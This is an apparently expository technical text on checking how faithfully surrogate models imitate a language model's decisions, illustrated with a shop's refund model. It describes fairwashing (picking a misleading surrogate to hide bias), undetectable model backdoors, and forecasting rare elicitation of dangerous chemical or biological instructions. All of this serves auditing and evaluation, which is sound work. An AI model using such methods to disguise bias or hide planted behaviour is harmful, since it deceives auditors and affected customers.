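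The researchers also refitted the rules' weights to the correct answers, keeping the same signals. Average fidelity barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.7%, and the rules still matched 63.7% of the mistakes. Learning from the classifiers' own decisions had helped the rules match about seven more of the 281 cases. Most of the 88.8% is agreement on correct answers, so the rules predict the classifiers' errors much less well than that average suggests.

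Similarly, a surrogate can be right in most cases and still miss a rare decision. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes small models trained on a larger language model's labels for articles. The best of them classified urgency correctly 72.4% of the time, judged against a panel's labels. Always answering "evergreen" would have scored about 74%. Only six articles were "breaking", and none of the small models detected them reliably.

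### Gaps between groups of people

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how much fidelity varies with sex or race. Their main measure is the shortfall of the worst group,

$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j)$$

where $F_j$ is the fidelity for group $j$. The surrogates were decision trees and additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input. The table gives the shortfall in percentage points when the target was a neural network:

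| Prediction | Groups | Tree | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 50,000 dollars | 2, by sex | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The gap is large on only one of the four data sets, the one with the most groups. Small groups have more room to differ from the average, as the decomposition shows, but the group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest. The measure also somewhat overstates the gap, because the lowest of several noisy estimates will fall below the average even if the true fidelities are equal.

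Plain fidelity can also hide a gap between groups. In one test on intensive care patients, the tree's fidelity differed by only 1.2 points between men and women, but its AUROC differed by 8.1 points. AUROC measures how well the surrogate ranks the cases that the target classifies as positive above the others.

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the gaps by repeating cases from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. On most data sets this did not help the trees, and in one test it made the gap much wider. The surrogates' inputs did not include sex or race, so one possible reason is that the trees still lacked the information that distinguished the groups.

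Some evidence also comes from language models. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods that score the importance of each word, including LIME, on GPT-2 and four models based on BERT, an older language model. Many of the test sentences came in pairs such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". All six methods could show significant differences between male and female inputs in how well the scores reflected the model's behaviour. The differences persisted in models trained only on balanced data. The models were small and each explanation covered a single input, so the result doesn't show how large the gap would be for a surrogate of a whole policy.

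A gap in fidelity can reverse what a reader concludes about a group. Count a referral as 1 and an approval as 0, and let $e$ be the surrogate's answer minus the model's. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that

$$D_g - D_h = \bar{e}_1 - \bar{e}_0$$

where $D_g$ and $D_h$ are the differences in referral rate between two groups under the surrogate and the model, and $\bar{e}_1$ and $\bar{e}_0$ are the average errors in each group. The shop's model refers 80% of requests with a legal threat and 29.5% of the others, a difference of 50.5 points. The tree refers none of the threats and 30.3% of the others, a difference of −30.3 points. An analyst who relied on the tree would conclude that customers who threaten to sue are less likely to face a referral, when the opposite is true. The totals would give no warning, because the tree and the model each refer exactly 3,000 requests.

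### Choosing a surrogate that looks fair

The shop's tree misleads by accident, but a company could choose a misleading surrogate on purpose. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named this practice and showed how to do it. In the paper's scenario, a company accused of discrimination responds with a readable surrogate that looks fairer than the model it actually uses.

Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

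$$(1-\beta) \times \text{disagreement} + \beta \times \text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ sets how much a fair appearance counts. The researchers generated many such lists for each of two random forests. They kept those that were at most half as unfair as the forest, then chose the one with the highest fidelity. For income predictions, the forest's unfairness was 0.13, and the chosen list had an unfairness of 0.058 and a fidelity of 90.8%. For reoffending, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%.

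A company can narrow the gap between groups in a surrogate with little loss of fidelity, especially when one group is small. Suppose it starts with a perfect copy of the model and changes decisions in only one group, which makes up a share $w$ of the people. Narrowing the gap by $\delta$ then lowers fidelity by $w\delta$. If the group is a third of the people, narrowing the gap by 7.2 points, as in the income example, lowers fidelity by 2.4 points. If the group is 1% of the people, the same change lowers it by less than a tenth of a point.

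A larger study confirmed that a surrogate can be made to look fairer than its target with little loss of fidelity. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) fitted logistic regressions that were at most half as unfair as their targets. Fidelity stayed above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default, close to what surrogates reached without the fairness constraint. Testing on people not used in the fitting rarely exposed the manipulation. Switching to another target model did not expose it either. One surrogate matched its own target on 95% of cases and three other models on 93 to 95%.

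Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that low fidelity in particular subgroups might reveal a manipulated surrogate, but comparing fidelity between the two groups may not be enough. By the formula of Balagopalan and colleagues, narrowing the gap by 7.2 points requires only that the disagreement rates in the two groups add up to at least 7.2%. The fairwashed income surrogate disagreed with its target on 9.2% of people overall, so its fidelity could have been identical in both groups. An auditor should therefore also count the disagreements in each direction, for instance how often the surrogate predicts a high income for a woman when the model does not, and how often it does the reverse.

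This requires access to the model's decisions. To see how much room there was for manipulation, an auditor can also search for the least and most unfair surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If the two differ widely in unfairness, the published surrogate's unfairness is weak evidence about the model's.

### Planting flaws to see what a search finds

It's hard to judge a search for rare failures without knowing which failures exist, so Liu and Yang (2026) planted the flaws themselves in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, audit regressions, boosted trees and small neural networks that predict death or dependency after a stroke from 25 columns of patient data.

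Liu and Yang made 24 copies of these models and planted one flaw in each. GPT-6 Astra could invent patients and see the models' predictions, but not their workings. It audited each copy three times, each time writing a surrogate and a list of problems.

| Planted flaw | Example | Share of patients affected | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low in a subgroup | Women with one type of vision loss | 6 to 13% | 24 of 24 |
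| Risk factor reversed | Drowsiness lowers predicted risk | 1 to 96% | 21 of 24 |
| Sudden step | Risk jumps above age 69 | 24 to 66% | 24 of 24 |

The auditor missed only the smallest reversal, which affected 18% of patients but moved their predictions by an average of 0.58 on the log-odds scale. In all three runs, it found a reversal that affected only the 1% of patients who were unconscious but moved their predictions by 3.85. Rarity matters less when an auditor can create as many unconscious patients as it needs, though this compares only two flaws.

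The surrogates were also accurate, with an average $R^2$ of 0.976 against the audited models' log-odds. The lists of problems were less reliable. A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failures described something real but small, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find in the model. The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But GPT-6 Astra also listed problems in most audits of the clean models, and there the first item passed the check in only 6 of 24 runs. The shop would have to check every report by querying its model again.

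A script without a language model found all 24 flaws, and all its reports passed. Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of known risk factors. GPT-6 Astra's prompt named the three kinds of problem, but it had no such list. The test therefore doesn't show how well either would find a kind of flaw that wasn't named in advance. The tested models also had named columns and repeatable outputs, whereas a refund model reads free text and sometimes changes its answer on the same input, which makes the search harder.

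### Checking fidelity slice by slice

The most direct way to search is to divide the test cases into slices and measure fidelity in each one. The shop should slice by more than the tree's own columns. Product category, message length, language and labelled concepts such as "legal threat" or "angry tone" can all reveal failures that slicing by date or amount would miss. Even a crude division, such as by data set, can reveal a lot. The fidelity of Gajcin and colleagues' concept rules differed widely from one data set to another.

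The shop then combines the attributes, because a failure may occur only when two or three conditions hold at once. Liu and Yang's script searched combinations of up to three conditions that covered between 2% and 50% of patients. The 2% minimum would have excluded the shop's legal threats, which make up 1% of requests.

It's better to rank slices by their number of excess disagreements than by fidelity alone. In a slice of $n_r$ cases, the excess is

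$$n_r(1 - F_r) - n_r(1 - F)$$

The tree disagrees with the language model on 80 legal threats, where the average rate would give 3, an excess of 77. A slice of two requests has a fidelity of zero if the tree gets both wrong, but its excess is only about 2.

Searching many slices also finds some that look bad only by chance. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 9,920 combinations of up to three conditions. If each contained 20 requests and the tree's true fidelity were 97% everywhere, about 26 of them would still have a measured fidelity of 80% or less. The shop should therefore search one half of its test data and confirm the results on the other half, or on newly written requests. The next section covers how many cases are needed to conclude that the tree is reliable in a region.

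A slice search can't find a region that no attribute describes, or one that needs more conditions than the search allows. If the model refers customers who mention a particular television consumer programme, the surrogate's failure on these cases will stay hidden until someone reads the disagreements and notices the programme's name. Reading all 300 of the shop's disagreements would take an afternoon and is probably worth doing before any automated search.

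### Fitting a second tree to the disagreements

The shop can also use a second tree to find the slices. It labels each request "agree" or "disagree" according to whether the first tree matched the model, then fits the second tree to those labels. The shop should give this tree every available column, including those the first tree lacked or didn't use.

Changing the labels makes a large difference to rare regions. The first tree is wrong on 80% of the threats and 2.2% of the other requests, so the threat question has a gain of 0.012. The tree is wrong on 5% of late requests and 2.5% of the others, so the date question has a gain of only 0.0002. The threat question's gain is now 60 times the date question's, whereas it is a fortieth of the date question's when CART predicts the model's decision.

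The shop should look at the disagreement rate in each leaf and ignore the majority answer, which will usually be "agree". The minimum leaf size also needs to be small, or the second tree will miss the region for the same reason the first did. Some disagreements will come from requests on which the model's answer varies from run to run. Leaving out requests where the five runs split three to two removes much of this noise, but could also remove a region where the model's answers really are inconsistent.

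A shallow decision tree can miss a group of surrogate errors that a slice search finds. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained a small neural network on simulated records of brain haemorrhage patients. The records understated deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of patients, so the network underestimated their risk. Liu and Yang fitted an additive surrogate to the network's predictions and searched the surrogate's errors with both methods. A tree three questions deep missed the women farmers and picked out patients with extreme values on a laboratory test. The slice search, an exhaustive search over combinations of conditions, found the women farmers in under a second but put the age limit at 70. GPT-6 Astra, with access only to the network's predictions, found the group with almost exactly the right boundaries in all three runs.

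The tree probably failed because greedy fitting misses questions that help only in combination, as in the earlier example of the missing parcels. The additive surrogate accounts for the average effect of being a woman and of being a farmer, so its errors average about zero in each group. The shop's legal threats are easier to find because one question identifies them. If the model referred only threats from new customers about electronics, the shop would be safer running both searches.

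This was a single test on one network, and Liu and Yang already knew what form the flaw took when they designed the exhaustive search. The later section on comparing versions uses the same kind of tree to describe where an old and a new model differ.

### Searching for counterexamples

A counterexample search creates new cases, while slices and disagreement trees can only use cases the shop already has. The search starts with a candidate surrogate, looks for an input on which it is expected to be wrong, runs the target model on that input, and refits the surrogate if the two disagree.

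Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, searched for counterexamples to surrogates of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. Their surrogates were automata, simple machines that move between a limited number of states as they read a sequence, then accept or reject it. They also built a rough map of the network's internal states. When the automaton and the map disagreed about a sequence, they ran the network on it to see which was wrong. If the automaton was wrong, they refitted it using the sequence as a counterexample, and if the map was wrong, they refined it and continued the search.

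In one test, two networks had learned to recognise sequences of letters and brackets in which every bracket is closed. The researchers compared their guided search with one that tried random sequences, giving each 400 seconds. The automata produced by guided search each agreed with their network on 99.98% of its training sequences. With random search, agreement was 87.12% for one network and 94.19% for the other. Random sequences rarely have balanced brackets, so they seldom reveal the mistakes of even a crude automaton that rejects almost everything. For one of the networks, guided search found ten counterexamples, most of them nested one level deeper than the one before, while random search found two.

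The guided search also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the guided search found that the network accepted a string without an @ sign. Random search found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds.

The method has limits even on these small networks. It needs access to their internal states, and the automaton and the map can agree with each other while both differ from the network. When a network's behaviour was complicated, the automaton grew large and the search ran out of time.

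The shop can't see inside a rented model, but a second surrogate can take the place of the map:

1. Fit the tree and a classifier on text embeddings to the same decisions.
2. Write new requests, or vary old ones, and keep those on which the tree and the classifier disagree.
3. Run the model five times on each of these.
4. Add the results to the table, look for what the tree's mistakes have in common, and refit both surrogates.
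5. Repeat until several rounds produce no new kind of mistake.

The shop needs five calls to the model if it writes a legal threat itself, compared with about 500 to find one in ordinary traffic. It still needs a separate random sample of requests to measure fidelity.

The search misses any region where both surrogates make the same mistake. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* recommends a similar check that compares three copies of a small model trained from different random starting points. It accepts their unanimous answers and sends split cases to a fallback. This takes little compute, but the copies can all agree on a wrong answer if none of them has learned what makes an article "breaking". Surrogates of different kinds, with different inputs, are less likely to make the same mistakes.

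No practical search can rule out every disagreement between a surrogate and a language model. Two decision trees are easy to compare completely, because a program can check each pair of leaves. But Vidal and Ferry note that deciding whether one tree always gives the same answer as an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A language model that reads free text is far more complicated than an ensemble of trees. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant behaviour that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. The shop's legal threats are much easier to find, since a single well-chosen letter exposes them, but the result matters to anyone who has reason to distrust the model's supplier.

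## Measuring how much of the input range the surrogate covers

Because no search can find every disagreement, the shop also needs to know how much of the input range its checks have reached. People use the word "coverage" for at least four quantities, and these can give very different figures for the same tree:

| Meaning of coverage | The shop's figure | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic the surrogate answers | 100%, because the tree never defers | Estimating savings |
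| Number of checked cases in each region | 100 with a legal threat, 9,900 without | Limiting the disagreement rate in a named region |
| Share of feature combinations tried | Say, 60 of the 80 in the vignette design | Finding facts that matter only together |
| Share of harm-weighted traffic in well-checked regions | 66%, with the weights given below | Choosing what to test next |

The share of traffic a surrogate answers affects cost, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A surrogate that approves every request answers all the traffic, even if many of its approvals are wrong.

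Counting feature combinations helps find cases that are rare in traffic. A log of 10,000 requests may well lack some of the 80 combinations in the earlier vignette design, such as a late request for a large sum with both a receipt and a threat. If the shop only wants to see every pair of values together, 20 vignettes are enough, because five dates and four amounts make 20 pairs and the same vignettes can cover all the other pairs. Testing every full combination soon becomes impractical, since ten more yes-or-no attributes would raise the number from 80 to 81,920. One letter per combination is also weak evidence, because customers can word a threat to sue in many ways.

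### How many cases a region needs

Suppose the tree and the model disagree on a share $p$ of the requests in some region. The chance that $n$ random requests from that region show no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 requests without a disagreement, the shop can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate in the region is below 1%, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number as 299 and traces the formal version of the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that no trial has shown. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings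 of investigating safety signals*, it also works within subgroups, such as one age group.

Legal threats make up 1% of the shop's traffic, so collecting 300 of them at random takes about 30,000 requests, or 33,000 to be 95% sure of getting enough. If the shop writes the threats itself, it needs only 300 requests. Either way, one disagreement raises the number of threats needed from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628.

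A stricter limit requires proportionally more cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 cases without an error. It also recommends setting a separate limit for each critical check and dividing the 5% chance of a wrong conclusion among the checks. If the shop wants to certify ten regions at once, each gets 0.5%, and the number of error-free cases needed per region rises from 299 to 528.

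The arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent and represent the region. Three hundred light rewrites of one angry letter count as far fewer than 300 independent cases, and letters written by staff include only the threats that staff can imagine. The shop should also compare the tree with the model's majority answer over repeated runs, because if single runs flip on 2% of threats, even a perfect surrogate is likely to fail the test.

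When failures are very rare, a test that finds none is weak evidence. Kaur calculates how much such a result should shift the odds between a failure rate and half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, it shifts the odds by a factor of almost 14 in favor of 0.5% over 1%, but by a factor of only 1.3 in favor of 0.05% over 0.1%.

A test aimed at the suspected fault can be far more informative than ordinary prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, a test exposes the fault 90% of the time if a model has it and gives a false alarm 10% of the time if not. One trial is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. For the shop, a well-written legal threat comes close to such a test, since the model refers 80% of threats but very few similar requests without one.

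### Weighting regions by harm

So far we have counted every disagreement equally. Suppose the shop decides that a wrong prediction about a legal threat does as much harm as 50 ordinary ones. Threats then make up 1% of traffic but 50/149, or 34%, of the possible harm. If we call a region well checked once it has 300 cases, and only the ordinary requests reach that number, coverage is 99% by traffic but 66% by possible harm.

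The same weights can divide up a test budget. If region $r$ holds a share $s_r$ of traffic, an error there costs $c_r$, and $n_r$ clean checks limit the error rate to $3/n_r$, then the highest plausible cost per request is

$$\sum_r s_r c_r \frac{3}{n_r}$$

For a fixed total number of checks, this limit is smallest when $n_r$ is proportional to $\sqrt{s_r c_r}$. With 1,000 checks, the shop would use about 415 on threats and 585 on everything else. If none of them finds a disagreement, the limit is about 9 units per 1,000 requests. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten threats and give a limit of about 130 units. These figures depend on the weights, which someone who knows the business has to choose.

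### What a PAC bound promises

The 3/n rule applies to a tree that the shop fixed before drawing the test cases. A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound can also apply to a tree the shop chose because it fits those cases. "Approximately" refers to a tolerated disagreement rate $\varepsilon$, and "probably" to a confidence of $1-\delta$.

The simplest version takes two steps. A bad tree, meaning one that disagrees with the model on more than $\varepsilon$ of inputs, matches the model on all of $m$ random cases with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If the fitting method can choose among $|H|$ trees, the chance that any bad one slips through is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

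$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

With a single tree and a $\delta$ of 5%, this is $3/\varepsilon$, which is the 3/n rule again. With a million possible trees and an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, it is about 1,700 cases.

This version assumes that one of the possible trees matches the model perfectly, which is unlikely for a language model. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the bound without that assumption, $2\ln(2|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, which is about 350,000 cases for the same numbers. It guarantees only that the chosen tree is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one available, and Torfah and colleagues warn that the best one may itself match the model poorly.

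It usually takes less work to fit the surrogate first and then test it on fresh cases. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this for small automata that imitate neural networks. It draws 600 new inputs and accepts an automaton only if the automaton and the network disagree on at most 30 of them. This guarantees at least 90% agreement with 95% confidence. The paper's formula is cautious, and an exact calculation for 30 disagreements in 600 raises the guarantee to about 93% at the same confidence. For the shop's 300 disagreements in 10,000 fresh requests, the exact calculation gives about 96.7%.

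If an automaton fails, Hong and colleagues refit it and test again on a new sample. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so allowing more attempts requires larger samples. Allowing ten attempts at the same overall confidence raises the size of each sample from 600 to about 1,060.

All these guarantees apply to the average over the distribution the cases came from, so a surrogate can meet a 1% error bound and still be wrong on every input in a region that holds 1% of inputs or less, such as the legal threats.

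To show that disagreement is at most 1% in every region that holds at least 1% of traffic, the shop would have to show that it is at most 0.01% overall. By the 3/n rule, that takes 30,000 random requests with no disagreements. This result would cover regions that nobody has thought of, whereas 300 targeted letters cover only one region. But a tree with 97% fidelity would produce about 900 disagreements in 30,000 requests, so the shop has to test each region separately.

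### PAC trees from BERT models

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) applied such a bound to four BERT-type models, which fill in missing words. The models chose "he" or "she" to start sentences such as "was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". Five periods of birth, nine places and eight occupations give 360 possible sentences.

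A small tree seldom matches every training case, so the researchers extended the bound to allow up to $k$ disagreements:

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|H|(k+1)\varepsilon^{1-k}}{\delta} + k\right] + k$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 20% and the confidence to 90%. By their calculation, a tree with three questions needs 124 training cases if it matches all of them, and 277 if it is allowed to miss ten. With 18 questions, it needs 321 and 474.

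The trees disagreed with the models on fewer than 20% of training cases, and those with 18 questions agreed with the models on every case. Occupation mattered most. The rule that a nurse is "she" made up half of the common rules counted, and most of the others said that industrialists, footballers and boxers are "he". An earlier study of the same models had found similar biases by another method.

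The guarantee is weak. If all sentences are equally likely, each occupation accounts for 12.5% of them, so a tree could stay within the 20% limit and still be wrong on every sentence about a nurse. The bound also still assumes that some tree in the class matches the model perfectly.

Six of the sixteen sample sizes that Ozaki and colleagues calculated exceed 360, the number of possible sentences. In those cases, testing every sentence once would have taken fewer queries and given the exact fidelity. When a task has only a few hundred possible inputs, testing them all is better than relying on a statistical bound. The shop can't do this because its refund model reads free text.

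### Letting the surrogate defer

A surrogate can also answer only the inputs on which it is likely to be right. Rida (2026), in *TRACER*, describes a system that does this for language models that sort messages into categories. It learns from the answers already stored in the model's production logs:

1. The surrogate, a light classifier on text embeddings, predicts the language model's label. The system fits several kinds of classifier and keeps the best.
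2. A second small model, the acceptor, estimates whether the surrogate will agree with the language model. It uses four numbers: the surrogate's highest probability, its second highest, the gap between them, and how spread out all the probabilities are.
3. On held-out messages, the system sets the acceptor score above which the surrogate may answer. It chooses the score that lets the surrogate answer the most traffic while agreement stays at or above a target set by the user.
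4. A gate tests the result on messages set aside for this purpose. The surrogate goes live only if it reaches the target and answers at least 5% of traffic. Otherwise the language model continues to answer everything.

If a surrogate meets the target on all messages, the system drops the acceptor and never defers. Rida tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target model on Banking77, which has 77 kinds of bank enquiry, and CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of request to an assistant:

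| Data set | Target agreement | Traffic answered | Agreement on test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 85% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Banking77 | 90% | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Banking77 | 95% | 83.2% | 95.9% |
| CLINC150 | 95% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Language inference | 85 to 95% | 0% | None |

On Banking77, deferral works as intended. The surrogate answers "I returned an item but don't see it on my account?" but defers on the vaguer "Why hasn't my return cleared my account?", although Sonnet gives both the same label. If the surrogate that answers everything is roughly the same as the one that defers, the figures imply that the surrogate would match Sonnet on only about 57% of the deferred messages. With Sonnet answering those, the combined system gives Sonnet's label 96.6% of the time. Rida estimates that this system would cut the yearly cost of handling 10,000 messages a day from about $9,500 to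 $1,600.

The language-inference task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The gate rejected every surrogate in nine tests with up to 10,000 training examples. These tests used the correct answers as labels, which should be easier to learn than a model's noisier answers. According to Rida, the surrogates failed because the answer depends on the logical relation between the two sentences, which the embeddings don't capture. Rejecting the surrogates was correct, because their answers would have been unreliable.

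On CLINC150, the gate accepted a surrogate that then missed the 95% target for agreement with Sonnet. Agreement was 95.2% on the calibration messages, so the system let the surrogate answer everything, but agreement on the test messages was 93.0%. Rida suggests that the test messages were harder. Selection may also have contributed, because a system that tries several classifiers and keeps one that passes will sometimes keep one that passed by chance.

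The margin was too thin to mean much anyway. With an observed rate of 95.2%, it takes about 31,000 held-out messages to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95%, and CLINC150 had only 18,000 logged answers in total. The method also produces thin margins by design, because it gives up any agreement above the target to answer more traffic. Over five daily refits on Banking77, the surrogate answered between 73% and 83% of traffic, while calibration agreement stayed between 95.0% and 95.3%. Rida recommends setting the target higher than the agreement needed. The shop could also require the lower confidence limit, rather than the observed figure, to be above the target.

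### The gate is an average too

Like fidelity, a gate that checks overall agreement can miss failures on particular kinds of input. If the 77 kinds of enquiry were equally common, a surrogate could get three of them entirely wrong and the rest right, and still pass a 95% threshold.

TRACER reports agreement for each category. The published examples range from 95.5% to 99.5%. Each covers 169 to 202 messages, but the test set averages only 40 per category, so the examples probably include messages used in training. Forty test messages would also be too few, because even agreement on all 40 leaves an upper bound of 7% on the disagreement rate. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 test messages per category with no disagreements, or about 4,500 in total.

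Deferral based on confidence can also miss the cases that matter most. Suppose the shop's tree defers in its two least reliable leaves, where it agrees with the model on 95% of requests. This sends 3,000 of the 10,000 requests back to the model and raises agreement on the rest from 97.0% to 97.9%. But the tree still gets 80 legal threats wrong, because they fall in the two leaves where it looks most reliable. A fixed rule that defers every legal threat sends back only 100 requests and raises agreement on the rest to 97.8%, but someone has to add that rule by hand.

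A deferring system also stops collecting the target model's answers on the traffic that the surrogate handles. Unless the system keeps sending a random share of that traffic to the target model, its operators can't detect the surrogate's mistakes on it. The next section, on monitoring, covers this problem.

### Checking a cheap proxy before each use

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) combine an average check with a check on every input. They use methods such as LIME, which needed 1,000 queries per explanation in their tests, to produce local explanations of expensive language models. To save money, they run those queries on a small language model and use a procedure called screen-and-apply to decide when its explanations are good enough to use.

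The screening happens once per task. On up to 50 inputs where the two models give the same answer, the researchers measure how well each explanation predicts the expensive model's answers to variations of the input. For each input $i$ they compute

$$d_i = q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i) - 0.9\,q_{\text{oracle}}(x_i)$$

where $q_{\text{proxy}}$ is the fidelity of the explanation made with the small model and $q_{\text{oracle}}$ that of the one made with the expensive model. The small model passes if a 99% confidence interval for the average of $d_i$ lies entirely above zero. After that, both models answer each new input once. If they agree, the small model supplies the explanation, and if not, the expensive model does.

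When the screening approved a small model, the approval was correct 98.9% of the time on average. When the approval was wrong, the cheap explanations were still at least 89% as faithful as the expensive ones on average. The method cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by up to 88%.

The screening averages over at most 50 inputs, so a region with 1% of inputs contributes, on average, at most half a case. The check on each input can catch a failure in a region of any size, provided the two models' answers differ. Matching answers don't rule out a failure, because *Surrogate Fidelity* found that language models often agree for different reasons. The check is worth the cost for Liu and colleagues because one call to the expensive model can save a thousand. For the shop's tree, each check would require the call that the tree was supposed to save.

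### Estimating what nobody has seen

Test results can also be used to estimate how much remains undiscovered. The Good-Turing estimator, published by Good in 1953, does this by counting the kinds of thing seen exactly once. Suppose the shop sorts its disagreements by cause and finds 12 causes that each occur only once in 10,000 requests. The chance that the next request reveals a new cause is then about 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

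A developer who keeps testing until such an estimate looks low enough will sometimes stop when it is low only by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On logs of coding agents, this bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and tighter even than one meant for a single check.

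Li and colleagues note that software testers usually try to cover the space of possible inputs evenly, while developers of AI systems want to cover actual use. Their bound weights inputs by how often they occur in use, so it can be very low even when many feature combinations remain untried. It also applies to the total probability of all undiscovered kinds of input, which could be one sizeable region or a hundred tiny ones. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) instead bounds the probability of the largest single category that a sample has missed.

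Another approach is to look at how close the model came to a behaviour that testing never produced. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in a single answer. A query with a probability of 1% usually looks harmless when run once, but it suggests that worse queries exist. The researchers convert each probability $p$ to a score $-\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, there is often a nearly straight line between the score and the logarithm of its rarity:

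$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

Here $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger $n$. Suppose one test query in 100 has a probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The line then predicts a probability of about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

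In the main test, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability, among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, that the model would give instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In 75% of cases in a smaller test based on complete answers, the method correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

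The shop could use this on requests that its tree approves, treating referral as the rare behaviour. With five runs per request, it can't distinguish a 1% chance of referral from none, so it would need either hundreds of runs or the model's probability for each answer. When Jones and colleagues had to sample answers, they used 100 to 500 per query.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that only their number grows. Even if that holds, a small test set may contain no queries from the part of the distribution that matters. A sample of 100 refund requests has a 37% chance of containing no legal threat. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary requests, and a line fitted to them would not reveal a separate group that the model refers to a person 80% of the time. Jones and colleagues also didn't test what happens when people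 adapt their queries to the model, as the shop's customers might if they learned that a legal threat gets a request referred to a person.

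## Predicting decisions and monitoring a running system

Once the shop knows where its tree is reliable, it can predict the model's decisions by running only the tree, or monitor the model by running both and checking the requests on which they disagree. Prediction is easier to judge than monitoring, because the shop can run the model afterwards and count the wrong predictions.

### Forecasting refusals

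Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trained classifiers to predict from a question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse to answer it. They first labelled about 1,700 of its responses by hand. The line between answering and refusing was not sharp, since ChatGPT sometimes answered a milder question or disputed the premise, and they counted both as refusals. They used these labels to train a separate classifier that recognised refusals in ChatGPT's responses with 96.5% accuracy. They then used it to label responses to 10,000 Quora questions, and trained the question-only classifiers on those questions and labels. On 985 hand-labelled Quora questions, a BERT model was right 75.9% of the time, logistic regression on words and short phrases 73.9%, and a random forest 72.2%.

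Always predicting "comply" would have been nearly as accurate, scoring about 69%. About 40% of the test questions were sincere, and ChatGPT complied with 93% of them. The other 60% were provocations, and it complied with 53% of those. The logistic regression relied on vocabulary, with "trump", "muslims" and "stupid" predicting a refusal and "what are" predicting an answer. ChatGPT's own randomness also limited how accurate the predictions could be, though Reuter and Schulze doubted that they had reached that limit.

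Newer models can predict their own refusals more accurately. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the same request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. Accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

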